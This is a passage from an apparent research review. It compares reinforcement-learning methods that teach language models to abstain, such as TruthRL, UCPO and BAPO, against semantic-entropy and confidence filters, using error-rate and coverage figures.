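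On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL answered 72.7 per cent of the questions and got 16.2 per cent of its answers wrong. A filter on the untrained model got 22.1 per cent of its answers wrong when it answered the same share of questions. The value of $d$ was 86.2 per cent for TruthRL and 86.8 per cent for the filter, so TruthRL's advantage came entirely from better answers ($g$ was 6.1 per cent).

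This filter used semantic entropy, which measures how much ten further answers to the question vary in meaning. Across three models and three datasets, $d$ averaged 84.6 per cent for semantic entropy and 84.3 per cent for TruthRL. It averaged 74.8 per cent for the kind of true-or-false score that Terven and colleagues used, so their baseline is fairly weak.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for correctness alone and added a small classifier that predicts from their internal activations whether an answer is correct. On average, this combination gave 1.5 points fewer wrong answers than TruthRL at the same coverage. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points, so the two approaches were about equally good. Unlike TruthRL, the classifier has a threshold that can be changed after training.

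The approaches can also be combined. Adding such a classifier to TruthRL sometimes gave the best results at low coverage, but the classifier could not recover answers the model had already declined to give.

### Which GRPO studies include a filter

A calibrated filter is a necessary baseline because a trained model can beat prompting and still do worse than the filter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, R-Tuning got 29.0 per cent of its answers wrong on average, while the untrained model filtered by semantic entropy got 23.6 per cent wrong at the same coverage. For UCPO, a GRPO variant that adjusts the advantage of abstaining, the figures were 32.0 and 24.6 per cent.

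Applying a threshold to a model's reported confidence makes the system abstain when confidence is low, so confidence training with a threshold is a direct alternative to training the model to say "I don't know". The main comparisons in *TruthRL*, *KARL* and Zhang and colleagues' work on AWA-RL do not include such a filter. *TruthRL* calls confidence training "orthogonal" to its method because a model that only reports confidence still answers every question.

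BAPO is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues tested three uncalibrated filters, but only on the untrained search agent, and the best had a reliability of 44.3, compared with an average of about 57 for BAPO. A fairer test would apply a filter to the agent trained for correctness alone, which answered 51.7 per cent of questions correctly. If filtering by token probability worked as well on that agent as on the untrained one, withholding 14 per cent of its answers would give about 48 per cent accuracy and 56 per cent precision. BAPO achieved 50.5 and 57.8 per cent, so it would probably still do better, but by a much smaller margin.
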